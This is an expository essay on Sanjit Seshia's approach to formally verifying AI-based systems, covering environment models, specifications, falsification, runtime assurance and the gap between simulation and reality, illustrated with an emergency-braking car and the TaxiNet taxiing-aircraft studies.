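# Sanjit Seshia on what formal guarantees can and cannot provide for learned AI

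## Who Sanjit Seshia is and what a formal guarantee requires

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking computer systems. Chip designers use them routinely, and software engineers use them to find bugs and security holes. Sanjit Seshia, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2016 that these methods can provide strong assurances about AI systems, sometimes including proofs. Each assurance holds only relative to a model of the system's surroundings and a written statement of what the system must do. Seshia thinks both are hard to obtain when the system learns.

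Seshia came to AI from automated reasoning. His doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon on a verifier called UCLID helped pioneer satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, according to a conference profile, PLDI's *Sanjit Seshia* (2016). An SMT solver takes a logical formula about numbers, arrays or other data and searches for values that make it true. If the formula describes an error in a program and the solver shows that no such values exist, the program is proven free of that error. CAV (2021), a conference on computer-aided verification, named him among 21 people honoured for the foundations of SMT. He has also worked on program synthesis, in which an algorithm builds a program to meet a specification, and on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control machinery such as brakes and robots, the subject of his textbook with Edward Lee, *Introduction to Embedded Systems* (2017). As well as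 applying formal methods to AI, he uses machine learning inside verification tools, and a keynote abstract, *Full-Stack AI-Enabled Formal Methods* (2025), covers more than twenty years of that work.

### What a verifier takes in and what its answer means

The scheme that Seshia applies to AI is older than his work on AI. Seshia (2012), in *Sciduction*, described verification as a decision problem with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property to verify, Φ. The verifier runs S and E together, a combination written S∥E, and decides whether

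S∥E ⊨ Φ,

which reads "every behaviour of S running in E satisfies Φ". If the answer is no, the verifier normally supplies a counterexample, a step-by-step execution that ends in a violation. If the answer is yes, some tools also supply a proof that another program can check.

A yes from the verifier is a much stronger result than a clean test record, because it covers every run possible under the models, including those nobody thought to test. But the result depends on the models. If E includes everything that can happen in reality and more, a yes carries over to reality, though the verifier may raise some false alarms about situations that never arise. If E leaves out something real, the proof is still mathematically correct but doesn't cover the missing case. If the constraints in E contradict one another, S∥E has no behaviours, so no behaviour can violate Φ, and the verifier will answer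 yes for any system.

Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, also uses this scheme, with different letters. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) notes that whoever runs a verification has to assume that the environment model and the property are correct, and may have to revise either one during the work. The environment model and the property also appear, as "world model" and "safety specification", in guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches named in a 2024 paper that Seshia co-authored.

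Seshia was already fairly gloomy about both inputs in a 2012 paper on ordinary hardware and software. He wrote that specifications are rarely complete, so deciding when verification is finished often means deciding whether the engineers have written enough properties, and the right ones. People usually build E by hand, and mistakes in it hide bugs. To prove that a program meets a time limit, for instance, an engineer needs a model of the processor and memory it runs on, and building that model for a relatively simple microcontroller could take several months.

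### From a device driver to a braking car

A device driver is the software an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware such as a network card. In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) lists drivers among the traditional successes of formal verification, because the variables through which the environment can influence a driver are well defined. Microsoft's checker for Windows drivers, which its builders looked back on in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, is a good example of the three inputs in practice.

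Here S is the driver's source code. Φ is a rule about how drivers must use Windows, such as that a driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. E takes more work because a driver is not a complete program. Windows calls it, and it calls Windows. The Microsoft team therefore wrote an artificial main program that can call any of the driver's entry points, along with simplified stand-ins for the Windows functions the driver uses. Where a real function might succeed or fail, the stand-in may return either result, and the verifier has to consider both.

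The engine, SLAM, then replaces the driver with a simpler program whose variables can only be true or false. By construction, this program has every behaviour of the original and possibly some extra ones. If it can't reach an error, neither can the driver, and SLAM has a proof. If it can, SLAM checks whether the path to the error is possible in the real code. If the path is impossible, SLAM uses it to find a fact the simplification dropped (say, whether x is greater than zero), adds that fact and tries again. This process isn't guaranteed to end, but in practice SLAM gave a definite answer over 96% of the time on large classes of drivers.

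That figure measures only the engine. Developing the environment model E and the specification Φ was slower. Microsoft formed the product team in 2002, and in the early years a senior manager complained that it took a PhD to develop the rules. In 2007 the team wrote guidelines for building rules and environment models, and after that, engineers and summer interns with no training in verification could build them. The version released with Windows 7 in 2009 had more than 210 rules, of which verification experts had written 60. All this work was for an interface that Microsoft itself had designed, and it was worthwhile partly because one rule could be used on thousands of drivers.

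*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) introduced an example that Seshia has used ever since, including in his 2022 article on verified AI. A car has an automatic emergency braking system. A camera films the road ahead, and a neural network decides whether the picture contains an obstacle. A controller uses the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle to operate the brakes. The camera, network, controller and vehicle together make up S. The environment E is the road, whatever is on it, and possibly the driver. Φ is the requirement that the distance to an obstacle ahead always stays above 5 metres.

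This Φ fits on one line. Specifying the network alone in the same way would require a mathematical definition of what a vehicle looks like, which nobody has. E is harder to write than in the Windows case, since no one can list in advance everything on a road that might affect the car. S is harder too, because a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, a number with more than four million digits, and the camera delivers a stream of such images.

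Dreossi and colleagues wrote that one "cannot expect to prove system correctness" for models of this kind. They instead used falsification, a guided search for behaviour that violates Φ. One tool sets the real network aside and analyses the car twice, once with an imaginary detector that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Comparing the results identifies the driving situations in which the detector's mistakes could matter. A second tool samples images from those situations to find ones the real network gets wrong. The first tool then checks whether such a mistake brings the car within 5 metres of the obstacle. Misreading an image of a distant object may be harmless, in which case the method ignores the mistake. The search stops when it finds a violation or when the computing budget runs out, but running out of budget does not prove that the system satisfies Φ.

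### What Seshia means by "verified AI"

Seshia nevertheless counts this kind of search as formal verification. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) apply the term to any verification technique that uses some aspect of formal methods. They explicitly include simulation guided by a formal specification, even when it relies on best-effort heuristics, though they acknowledge that others call such methods "semi-formal". They have a reason to call it formal, since writing Φ in logic lets a computer judge every simulated run and steer the search towards violations. But someone who hears that a team has applied formal methods to a self-driving car will probably think of a theorem about all the car's behaviour, when the team may have run a few thousand well-chosen simulations. It therefore helps to check whether a result from this literature is a proof, a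 counterexample, or a search that found no counterexample.

The definition of verified AI has loosened in the same direction. In the version dated 1 July 2016, it meant AI-based systems that are "proven to satisfy" properties stated in a mathematical formalism. By 2019 Seshia, writing alone, defined it as systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" with respect to mathematically specified requirements. His group's project site, Berkeley LearnVerify, uses the same words. Proof is now an ideal rather than a condition, but the requirements must still be stated mathematically. Under the newer wording, a thorough falsification campaign can count as progress towards verified AI, but good behaviour against a standard that nobody has written down still can't.

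The paper is best known for its five challenges, and those changed too. Seshia presented the later list in a January 2021 talk, *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021). A revised version of the paper came out in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2022, and Seshia discusses it in CACM's video *Toward Verified AI*. The project site credits the later list to the 2016 paper without mentioning that the original list was slightly different.

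| Challenge | What it involves for the braking car | July 2016 list | Later list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment modelling | Describing traffic, pedestrians and the driver | Yes | Yes |
| Formal specification | Stating what the car must and must not do | Yes | Yes |
| Modelling learned systems | Representing the neural network in a form that a verifier can handle | Yes | Yes |
| Computational engines | Searching the possible behaviours in reasonable time | Yes | Yes |
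| Training and test data | Generating realistic images that expose errors | Yes | Part of computational engines |
| Correct-by-construction design | Building the car so that it meets Φ from the start | No | Yes |

Three of the challenges that follow from this scheme concern the inputs E, Φ and S, and another concerns the engines that decide the answer. Seshia and colleagues expected no general solution for the engines, because many of the underlying problems are probably undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance. They suggested looking for easier classes of problem that are still realistic, or accepting methods that sometimes give no answer or a wrong one.

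Correct-by-construction design removes the need to check a finished system, but it still depends on the two inputs that are difficult to get right, the environment and the specification. In Seshia's 2012 formalization, a synthesis problem is the pair ⟨E, Φ⟩, where the algorithm receives an environment E and a specification Φ and has to produce a system S that satisfies Φ in E. If E contains no car that cuts in from the next lane, the synthesized braking system is guaranteed only for roads on which no car cuts in. A careless Φ causes a similar problem. If it requires only that the car keep more than 5 metres from every obstacle on the road, a car that never leaves its garage satisfies it.

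This is why solving the other challenges means nothing if the first two are not met. An engine that is too weak returns no answer, as SLAM did for a few per cent of drivers, and the engineers know they have no proof. If E or Φ is wrong, the engine may report success after checking something the engineers did not intend, and a faster engine does not fix this. A bad model of S can mislead in the same way, but the engineers can compare it with the real S. They cannot check E as fully, because they do not have access to everything that can happen on the road.

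Recent progress in AI makes the imbalance easier to see. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one formal-methods specialist, using consumer AI subscriptions, built a computing stack in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, with verification at every layer. Expert teams had needed years to build the landmarks in this field, such as the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel. Proving conventional hardware and software correct therefore takes much less effort than it used to. Easier proofs would help with the engines and perhaps with the models of learned components, but not with determining what will be on the road or what the car should do about it.

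Seshia lists the "challenges" of verified AI side by side, and treats the complexity of learned components and the limits of verification engines as serious problems in their own right. He comes closest to singling one out in the 2019 paper, where he calls the unknown variables of the environment "a particularly vexing problem". Calling E and Φ the "bottleneck" summarizes his argument, but the term is not his. They have priority because every answer the scheme gives is an answer about them.

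## Why the model of the environment limits what can be proved

A proof covers only what is in E, the model of the environment, so the cautious choice is to have E allow every possible behavior. Engineers call such a model nondeterministic, meaning that it lists what could happen next without assigning probabilities. Microsoft used nondeterministic models as stand-ins for Windows functions.

If the environment model E lets every driver near a self-driving car do anything physics allows, one of them can always swerve into it. No controller can prevent that crash, so the verifier reports a violation whether the design is good or bad. Seshia and colleagues expected a model like this to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice.

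An engineer could stop the alarms by narrowing the environment model E, for example by assuming that drivers stay in lane unless they signal and that pedestrians use crossings. But the proof would then no longer cover drivers who change lanes without signalling, who are a large part of the reason for having automatic brakes.

Seshia's solution is to use probabilities where someone can estimate them and to leave choices unrestricted everywhere else. The standard formalism, a Markov decision process, alternates unrestricted choices with random steps whose probabilities the engineer specifies. A pedestrian's decision to step off the kerb might be unrestricted, while walking speed follows a measured distribution. The verifier then computes the highest probability of a violation over all possible choices.

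Probabilities estimated from data are uncertain, and Seshia wants that uncertainty kept in the model. Suppose recordings suggest a 2% chance per minute that a neighbouring car cuts in. If the minutes are independent, the chance of at least one cut-in over ten minutes is about 18%. If the data only support a range of 1% to 3%, the chance is between about 10% and 26%, and a careful engineer has to design for 26%. Convex Markov decision processes, which Seshia and colleagues recommend, handle such ranges. The range is still only as reliable as the recordings, and it doesn't cover cities where none were made.

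To write such models, Seshia's group built Scenic, a programming language in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over how the objects in them behave. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) gives a program of about ten lines for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. In it, the time is between 6 am and 6 pm, it rains a third of the time and only under certain types of cloud, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. A simulator turns each sample into images. Because E is written as a program, a pilot can read it and object that it rains more often than that, which is hard to do when the only description of the environment is a set of training images.

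### Parameters, dynamics and variables

In his 2019 paper, Seshia separates three kinds of uncertainty about an environment. The mildest is uncertainty about parameters. Engineers know which variables matter and which equations govern them, but not some of the values, such as the grip of a wet road, which they can estimate from data. With uncertainty about dynamics, engineers know the variables but not how those variables will change. For example, a sensor can measure the position of the next car but not what its driver will do. One approach is to learn models of drivers, as Seshia's group has done with people in driving simulators. With uncertainty about variables, engineers don't fully know what the environment contains.

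A slide in his 2021 talk, headed "Know Your Assumptions!", lists the three in the same order and marks unknown agents and objects as the most challenging. They are hardest because both halves of his remedy need a list of variables, either to define a probability distribution over them or to state which options are left open. An engineer who has never thought of a mattress falling off a lorry can't give it a probability or leave its behaviour open.

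In the small example of the taxiing aircraft, steering relied on TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations and used them to train a monitor that predicts, from the weather, the time of day and the starting position, when the aircraft will stray too far. The monitor mainly raised alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow seemed to cause errors in the network's estimates. But even with the monitor running, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers at 1,000 feet. A long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline there, and the monitor's inputs did not include skid marks. After the researchers added them, a new monitor switched to the backup controller in time. They could find the missing variable because the flight simulator draws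 skid marks. If it had left them out, none of the 500 runs would have shown the problem.

### Working backwards from the system

To deal with unknown variables, Seshia proposes introspective environment modelling, in which an algorithm analyses the system and works out what must be true of the environment for the system to be safe. The usual procedure is to describe an environment first and then check whether the system is safe in it.

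The inputs are the system S, the specification Φ and a sensor model Σ, which is the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce. The output is an assumption Ψ such that

S satisfies (Ψ ⇒ Φ) in every environment consistent with Σ.

Ψ may refer only to the system's own state, its sensor readings and its commands to the motors or brakes, so nobody has to list the environment's variables.

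This requirement alone allows useless solutions. If no environment can meet Ψ, the implication holds for any system, just as it does when the constraints in E contradict each other. If Ψ is simply Φ, the implication is again true, but the alarm sounds only at the moment of the crash. Seshia rules out the first solution by asking for the weakest assumption that works, and the second by requiring Ψ to fail well before Φ does, so that the system has time to act. Ψ must also take little effort to monitor, ideally an amount that does not grow as the journey gets longer.

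The specification has to change as well. The engineers' real requirement, Φ*, is that the car never touches any object. But the car cannot check its distance from an object it does not sense, so Seshia replaces Φ* with Φ, a requirement about sensed objects over a short window of time. The replacement is legitimate only if, in every environment consistent with Σ, a system that satisfies Φ also satisfies Φ*. The guarantee then depends much less on E and more on Σ. If the real sensor misses an object that it should detect according to Σ, the guarantee does not cover that object. Seshia thinks the change is worthwhile because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. I see no reason to doubt that comparison, but a good model of even one sensor is hard to build.

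### The highway example

Seshia illustrates the idea with an autonomous car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) in an empty left lane. Five slower cars, A to E, are in the right lane, and any of them might pull out. The car's lidar, a laser sensor, detects all of them perfectly, and its controller reacts instantly. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars 2 metres, so cars centred in adjacent lanes are 1 metre apart. The braking distance is 40 metres. Seshia derives from this the assumption Ψ that A drifts sideways at less than 1 m/s and B at less than 0.5 m/s. C, D and E are beyond the braking distance and may do anything. The car rechecks Ψ every few milliseconds.

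He does not derive the two limits separately, but they fit if the car reaches A after 1 second and B after 2, since each has 1 metre to cross. The 2 seconds are also the time he allows for stopping, and here the arithmetic goes wrong. Two seconds is how long the car takes to cover 40 metres at full speed. With constant braking,

deceleration = v²/2d = 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 m/s²

stopping time = 20/5 = 4 s.

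A car that stops in 2 seconds needs twice that deceleration and covers only 20 metres. B's limit falls from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s and A's from 1 to about 0.85 m/s with the corrected figures, ignoring the lengths of the cars.

The difference is large enough to cause a crash. Say B is 38 metres ahead, not moving forward, and drifting at 0.4 m/s, which Ψ permits. The autonomous car brakes at once and reaches B after 3.1 seconds. By then B has drifted more than 1.2 metres, enough to close the 1-metre gap, and the car hits it at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). A verifier using the 2-second figure would have approved the design, and the monitor would have detected nothing wrong when braking began.

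The slip shows how a guarantee depends on the choices behind it, though it does not damage the method, since the example is only an illustration. Seshia gives braking distances of 24 to 48 metres, depending on the road surface. On a surface that needs 48 metres, a car 45 metres ahead matters, yet Ψ does not restrict what that car does. Each tenth of a second of reaction time adds 2 metres. These are all uncertainties about parameters, which are the easiest kind.

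Seshia found the manual reasoning tedious and wants algorithms to do it. He demonstrates one from earlier work with colleagues that treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It maps every way the opponent can force a violation, then looks for the lowest-penalty set of moves to forbid at least T steps before a violation. In his example, car A must keep car B in view on a road of ten squares, while car C may cut in between them. With T set to 1, the algorithm returns three forbidden moves, all from a single arrangement of the cars. If C makes one of them, a human driver gets one step's notice.

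He acknowledges that this is far from a real road. The algorithm builds the whole graph of possible moves, which becomes unmanageable for large problems, and it works only where dividing the world into squares makes sense. The sensor model is "highly simplified". Two years later, Torfah and colleagues, including Seshia, still called the steps taken so far "very preliminary".

### Runtime assurance

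By 2022 Seshia and his co-authors had conceded that there will always be environments in which they have no provable guarantee. Their answer is runtime assurance, a way to prepare for the possibility that an assumption fails. The usual design, called Simplex, has an advanced controller that performs well but may contain a neural network nobody can verify, and a slower, safe controller that engineers have verified in advance. A decision module monitors the system and switches between them.

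*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), which Seshia co-wrote, turned this design into a programming framework for robots. At intervals of Δ, the decision module works out every state the robot could reach within 2Δ, whatever the advanced controller does. If any of those states is unsafe, the safe controller takes over. The advanced controller regains control once the robot is in a smaller region from which no sequence of commands could lead to an unsafe state within 2Δ.

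Under the accompanying theorem, the robot never leaves its set of safe states, provided that both controllers run on schedule and the safe controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely from any safe state. The safe set must therefore account for speed, because if a car is 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s, no controller can prevent the crash. Apart from running on schedule, the advanced controller only needs to have a known range of possible commands. This is a real gain for learned systems because engineers no longer need a faithful model of the neural network.

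SOTER switches between an advanced controller and a safe one, but its guarantees still depend on a model of everything outside the advanced controller. In the main case study, a drone patrolling a city, Desai and colleagues assumed that obstacles never move and their positions are known in advance, that there is no wind, and that the drone's estimate of its own position has bounded error. On one test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them. The advanced controller alone sometimes led to collisions.

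In 104 hours of simulated flight, there were 109 cases in which a safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure. There were also 34 crashes, and in each one the decision module had switched correctly but the computer did not run the safe controller in time. If the two counts don't overlap, as the wording suggests, the safe controller ran too late in about a quarter of emergencies. The crashes don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the controllers run on schedule. Desai and colleagues believed that a real-time operating system, which is built to meet such deadlines, would prevent these crashes. But the assumption that failed was about the drone's own computer, which is much easier to model than an environment such as a city.

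The original dilemma also arises at run time. Torfah and colleagues note that a monitor designed never to miss a danger usually raises so many false alarms that people ignore it. They prefer a monitor that allows both missed dangers and false alarms but penalizes missed dangers more heavily, and they accept that it lacks the hard guarantees of a monitor derived from a specification. The system also needs a fallback. A taxiing aircraft can stop and wait for a human, but a car with 40 metres to spare has little room to do so.

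Introspective modelling and runtime assurance fit together because the decision module could use Ψ to determine when to switch. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) describes plans to combine them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues still propose Simplex in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. Their design also depends on an explicit model of the objects around the machine, and they warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar situations will introduce errors into that model.

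### From the simulator to the track

In most of this work E is in practice a simulator, so it matters whether simulated results hold on a road. Fremont, Kim, Seshia and colleagues tested this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a real Lincoln running the Apollo 3.5 driving software. They wrote a Scenic program in which the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, and ran 1,294 simulations, of which 2% violated the safety requirement. From these they chose seven test cases, ranging from collisions to comfortably safe runs, and staged them in a total of 23 runs on a test track.

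Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were unsafe on the track. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track. With 23 runs in total, these percentages must correspond to 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. The software lost track of the pedestrian several times, so the search found a real weakness, far more efficiently than random driving would have. The result is much weaker as evidence of safety. One of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 32%, even if the runs were independent. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees from.

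In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of mismatch false alarms, where a simulated failure does not recur in reality, and false confidence, where the simulator misses a real failure. The track study had three false alarms and one case of false confidence, which is the dangerous kind for a proof. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that 76% tried to reduce it. Only 61 measured it in more than one way, for example in both the sensor data and the car's behaviour, and even that does not establish which discrepancies change the outcome of a test. Practitioners interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) also reported that evidence from simulation does not always transfer reliably to deployed vehicles.

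Seshia's group has since looked for a cheaper check than a test track. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) take a scenario, written in Scenic, in which the system failed in simulation, and search labelled recordings of real driving for moments that match it. Engineers can then run the system on the real sensor data and see whether it fails again. If the search finds nothing, they learn that the scenario is missing from their data. This works well for identifying simulated failures that do not recur on real data. It is less help in finding real failures that the simulator misses, because the search starts from failures the simulator has already produced. The recorded traffic also does not change in response to what the car under test would have done.

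Other researchers are trying to quantify the gap. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, including in states they never sampled. A designer can then build a controller on the simple model and leave a margin for the difference. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to simulators with random behaviour, with a bound that holds at a chosen level of confidence. Both bounds cover only the difference between the model and the simulator, so applying them to the physical world requires assuming that the simulator closely matches it.

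Extending a guarantee from simulation to reality takes either another assumption or real trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes both options. Vincent and colleagues assume a maximum gap between simulation and reality, and the more cautious their assumption, the vaguer the certificate. Badithela and colleagues measure the gap with paired trials, such as moving the same red box from the same starting position in a simulator and in a laboratory. These trials measure the gap only for the kinds of situation that someone has thought to stage.

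## Why he asks for system-level and quantitative guarantees

Even with a perfect model of the environment, a verifier needs a specification Φ, and nobody can define a pedestrian or a vehicle in terms of pixel values. In his talk slides *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) asks how one would specify "a car". A hand-coded detector would need the same definition, so the problem is not specific to deep learning.

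Engineers who train networks use labelled examples instead. The labels define the right answer only for the images in the collection. Dreossi and colleagues used 1,000 images to train a small network to recognise cows on a road, holding back a fifth of them for testing. The network was right on 95% of the held-back images. They then varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and simulated the car's response to images that the network got wrong. The car hit the cow in most of these runs. The 95% was a fair measure of accuracy on the held-back images, but it didn't show where the errors clustered or which ones would cause a crash.

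### From the whole car to the detector

"When the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem," wrote Seshia and colleagues. Their proposal is to specify the whole system and leave the detector without a definition of its own. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the braking car's requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time:

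G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ]

G means "at all times", and Δ is the required distance. The formula doesn't mention pixels, labels or a neural network.

Engineers can then work backwards to find out when the detector has to be right. In the main experiment by Dreossi and colleagues, the car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 40 mph, and Φ is simply that they never collide. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the car relies on its camera and network for an early warning. Let U⁺ be the set of starting speeds and distances from which the car stays safe with the imaginary detector that is always right, and U⁻ the smaller set for the one that is always wrong. The detector matters in

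U⁺ \ U⁻,

the cases that are in U⁺ but not in U⁻. Everywhere else the car either avoids the vehicle without the detector's help or crashes despite it.

To look for errors inside this region, Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures that varied the vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, an image classifier, tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road. Such a miss from 45 metres led to a crash at 27 mph, but a possible failure at 25 mph was harmless. Moving the vehicle to the side of the road, where AlexNet recognised it, prevented the 27 mph crash. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than 5 metres away, but the miss made no difference because the radar covers that range.

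The method narrows the problem a great deal, but Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that the derived constraints show where to search for counterexamples and are not "a specification for the DNN itself". The region's boundary is also approximate, since it comes from sampled simulations. Finally, the method assumes that the always-wrong detector is the worst possible one. That is plausible for a car that only has to brake, but in other systems a detector that switches between right and wrong answers could do more harm than one that is consistently wrong.

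Some networks have no larger system around them to specify. For example, a loan-approval network's decision is the output of the whole system. Engineers can still write partial requirements, for instance that raising an applicant's income, all else equal, never turns an approval into a refusal. They can also use specification mining, in which an algorithm infers a requirement from observed behaviour. If the detector reported the vehicle before 35 metres in every safe run, the algorithm might propose that as a rule. Seshia and colleagues think such a "likely specification" is good enough for testing a component, but it generalises from the observed runs, so it can miss cases those runs didn't include.

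### Why small pixel changes are not enough

Much of the research on verifying neural networks avoids defining a pedestrian in a different way. It starts from one image x and tries to prove that no small change to the pixels alters the network's answer:

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Here f is the network and ε is the largest change allowed. This property, called local robustness, is precise, and a verifier can prove it for some networks.

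Seshia asks three questions about proofs that a network tolerates small pixel changes: whether these changes can occur in the real environment, what happens under large pixel changes that leave the scene equivalent, and how an error affects the system that contains the network. The second question exposes the biggest gap. Repainting a white car black changes thousands of pixels by almost their full range, so a proof for a small ε does not cover it, although the braking system should react to both cars the same way.

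Seshia therefore prefers to search over semantic features, which are properties of the scene such as a car's colour or the time of day. A renderer R turns a scene description s into an image. Semantic robustness requires that similar scenes s and s′ produce similar answers f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)). *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) also describes a system-level version, in which an input counts as adversarial if it makes the whole system violate its specification.

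Changing semantic features instead of individual pixels makes the search much smaller. The braking experiment varied three numbers per picture, while each picture contains 1.8 million pixel values. Failures also come with a description an engineer can act on, such as "dim light, vehicle in the middle of the road". But the search covers only the features someone has listed and only images the renderer can draw. It is also a poor defence against someone who can tamper with the image directly. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) accept this in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, and say that arbitrary changes are still worth studying for security, but they want semantic changes to take priority.

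### Margin, probability and confidence

Formal-methods researchers usually write requirements that are true or false, while machine-learning researchers write scores to maximise. True-or-false requirements are easier to combine, and scores are easier to optimise, so Seshia recommends logics that support both forms. The term "quantitative guarantee" can refer to three different numbers, which are easy to confuse.

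A margin measures how far a single run is from violating the requirement. For the braking car it is

ρ = (smallest distance during the run) − Δ.

If Δ is 5 metres and the car comes no closer than 7.4 metres, the margin is 2.4 metres. If it comes within 4.1 metres, the margin is −0.9 metres and the run violates Φ. The margin can guide a search tool, because a run with a margin of 0.2 metres is a better place to look for a crash than one with a margin of 20 metres.

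A probabilistic guarantee is about a whole distribution of runs, D:

p = P(a run drawn from D violates Φ).

Suppose the car violates Φ on 3% of wet trips and 0.3% of dry ones. If a third of trips are wet, p is 1/3 × 3% + 2/3 × 0.3% = 1.2%. If two thirds are wet, p for the same car is 2.1%, so p depends on the climate as well as the car.

Statistical confidence concerns the estimate of p. Engineers rarely know p and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If n independent runs drawn from D all satisfy Φ, then with confidence c

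p ≤ 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

The same 300 clean runs give an upper bound on p of about 1% at 95% confidence, or about 2.3% at 99.9% confidence. A confidence of 95% means that if engineers repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of the bounds would be correct. It doesn't mean that the car is safe 95% of the time, and it assumes that D is the right distribution.

### What takes the place of proof

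Seshia accepts less than proof partly because verification is undecidable in general. A car is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines continuous motion with discrete switches, such as from cruising to braking. Seshia and colleagues point out that even for linear hybrid systems, no algorithm can always decide whether the system can reach a given state, such as a collision.

This argument from undecidability is weaker than it may sound, because undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but any particular system may have a proof. Verifying ordinary programs is undecidable too, yet SLAM nearly always gave an answer. The more practical obstacles for a learned system are that its simulator may be a black box and its perception component has no specification.

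Falsification and probabilistic analysis can both work with a black box. A falsifier can show that the design fails in the simulated environment, but when it finds no violation, it can't give the probability of one, because a search that steers towards violations doesn't sample fairly from D. Independent random runs do support a bound on p, though a bound of 1% still allows one violation in every hundred runs.

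### The taxiing aircraft

VerifAI, a toolkit from Seshia's group, combines these ideas. It samples or searches scenes written in Scenic, simulates the system, calculates each run's margin and records the failures. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues applied it to an early version of TaxiNet, the Boeing system behind the taxiing aircraft, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

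Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because it could start up to 8 metres away, the researchers gave it 10 seconds to get there and then required it to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. They varied six features, including the time of day, cloud type and starting position. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. Because the runs were sampled at random, 55.2% is a fair estimate of the success rate for the distribution in the Scenic program, to within about 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

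The recorded margins helped explain the failures. Performance was poor in the early morning, when the light was dim, and about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a crossing runway hid the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected that the aircraft's own shadow was the cause, and when they switched shadows off in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position, the aircraft met the requirement in every failed case they re-ran, so the network's estimates had caused all of those failures.

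| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the crossing and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

All the retrained versions used training sets of the original size. The last one did better at the crossing but worse on the rest of the runway. The researchers also trained the 82% version further with added pictures of the crossing, and its success rate fell to 73%. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

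A footnote in the study is more worrying than the failure rate. The researchers had included a tyre mark among the features but removed it because its effect was negligible. One artificial mark seems not to have represented well the long stretch of skid marks where Torfah and colleagues later found the aircraft leaving the runway.

### Mixing proofs with tests in ScenicProver

VerifAI tests the system as a whole, so earlier results go out of date whenever a component changes. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which Seshia co-wrote, instead divides the system into components and gives each an assume-guarantee contract. A contract pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G, and a run satisfies it if G holds whenever A does (A ⇒ G). For example, a sensor's contract might guarantee an accurate distance, assuming it isn't raining.

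ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence that a contract holds. Engineers can test a component in simulation, which gives a probability bound with a stated confidence. They can prove the contract in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. Or they can assume it, for example because a manufacturer has certified a sensor. The tool combines the evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that shows which tests, proofs and assumptions support the final result.

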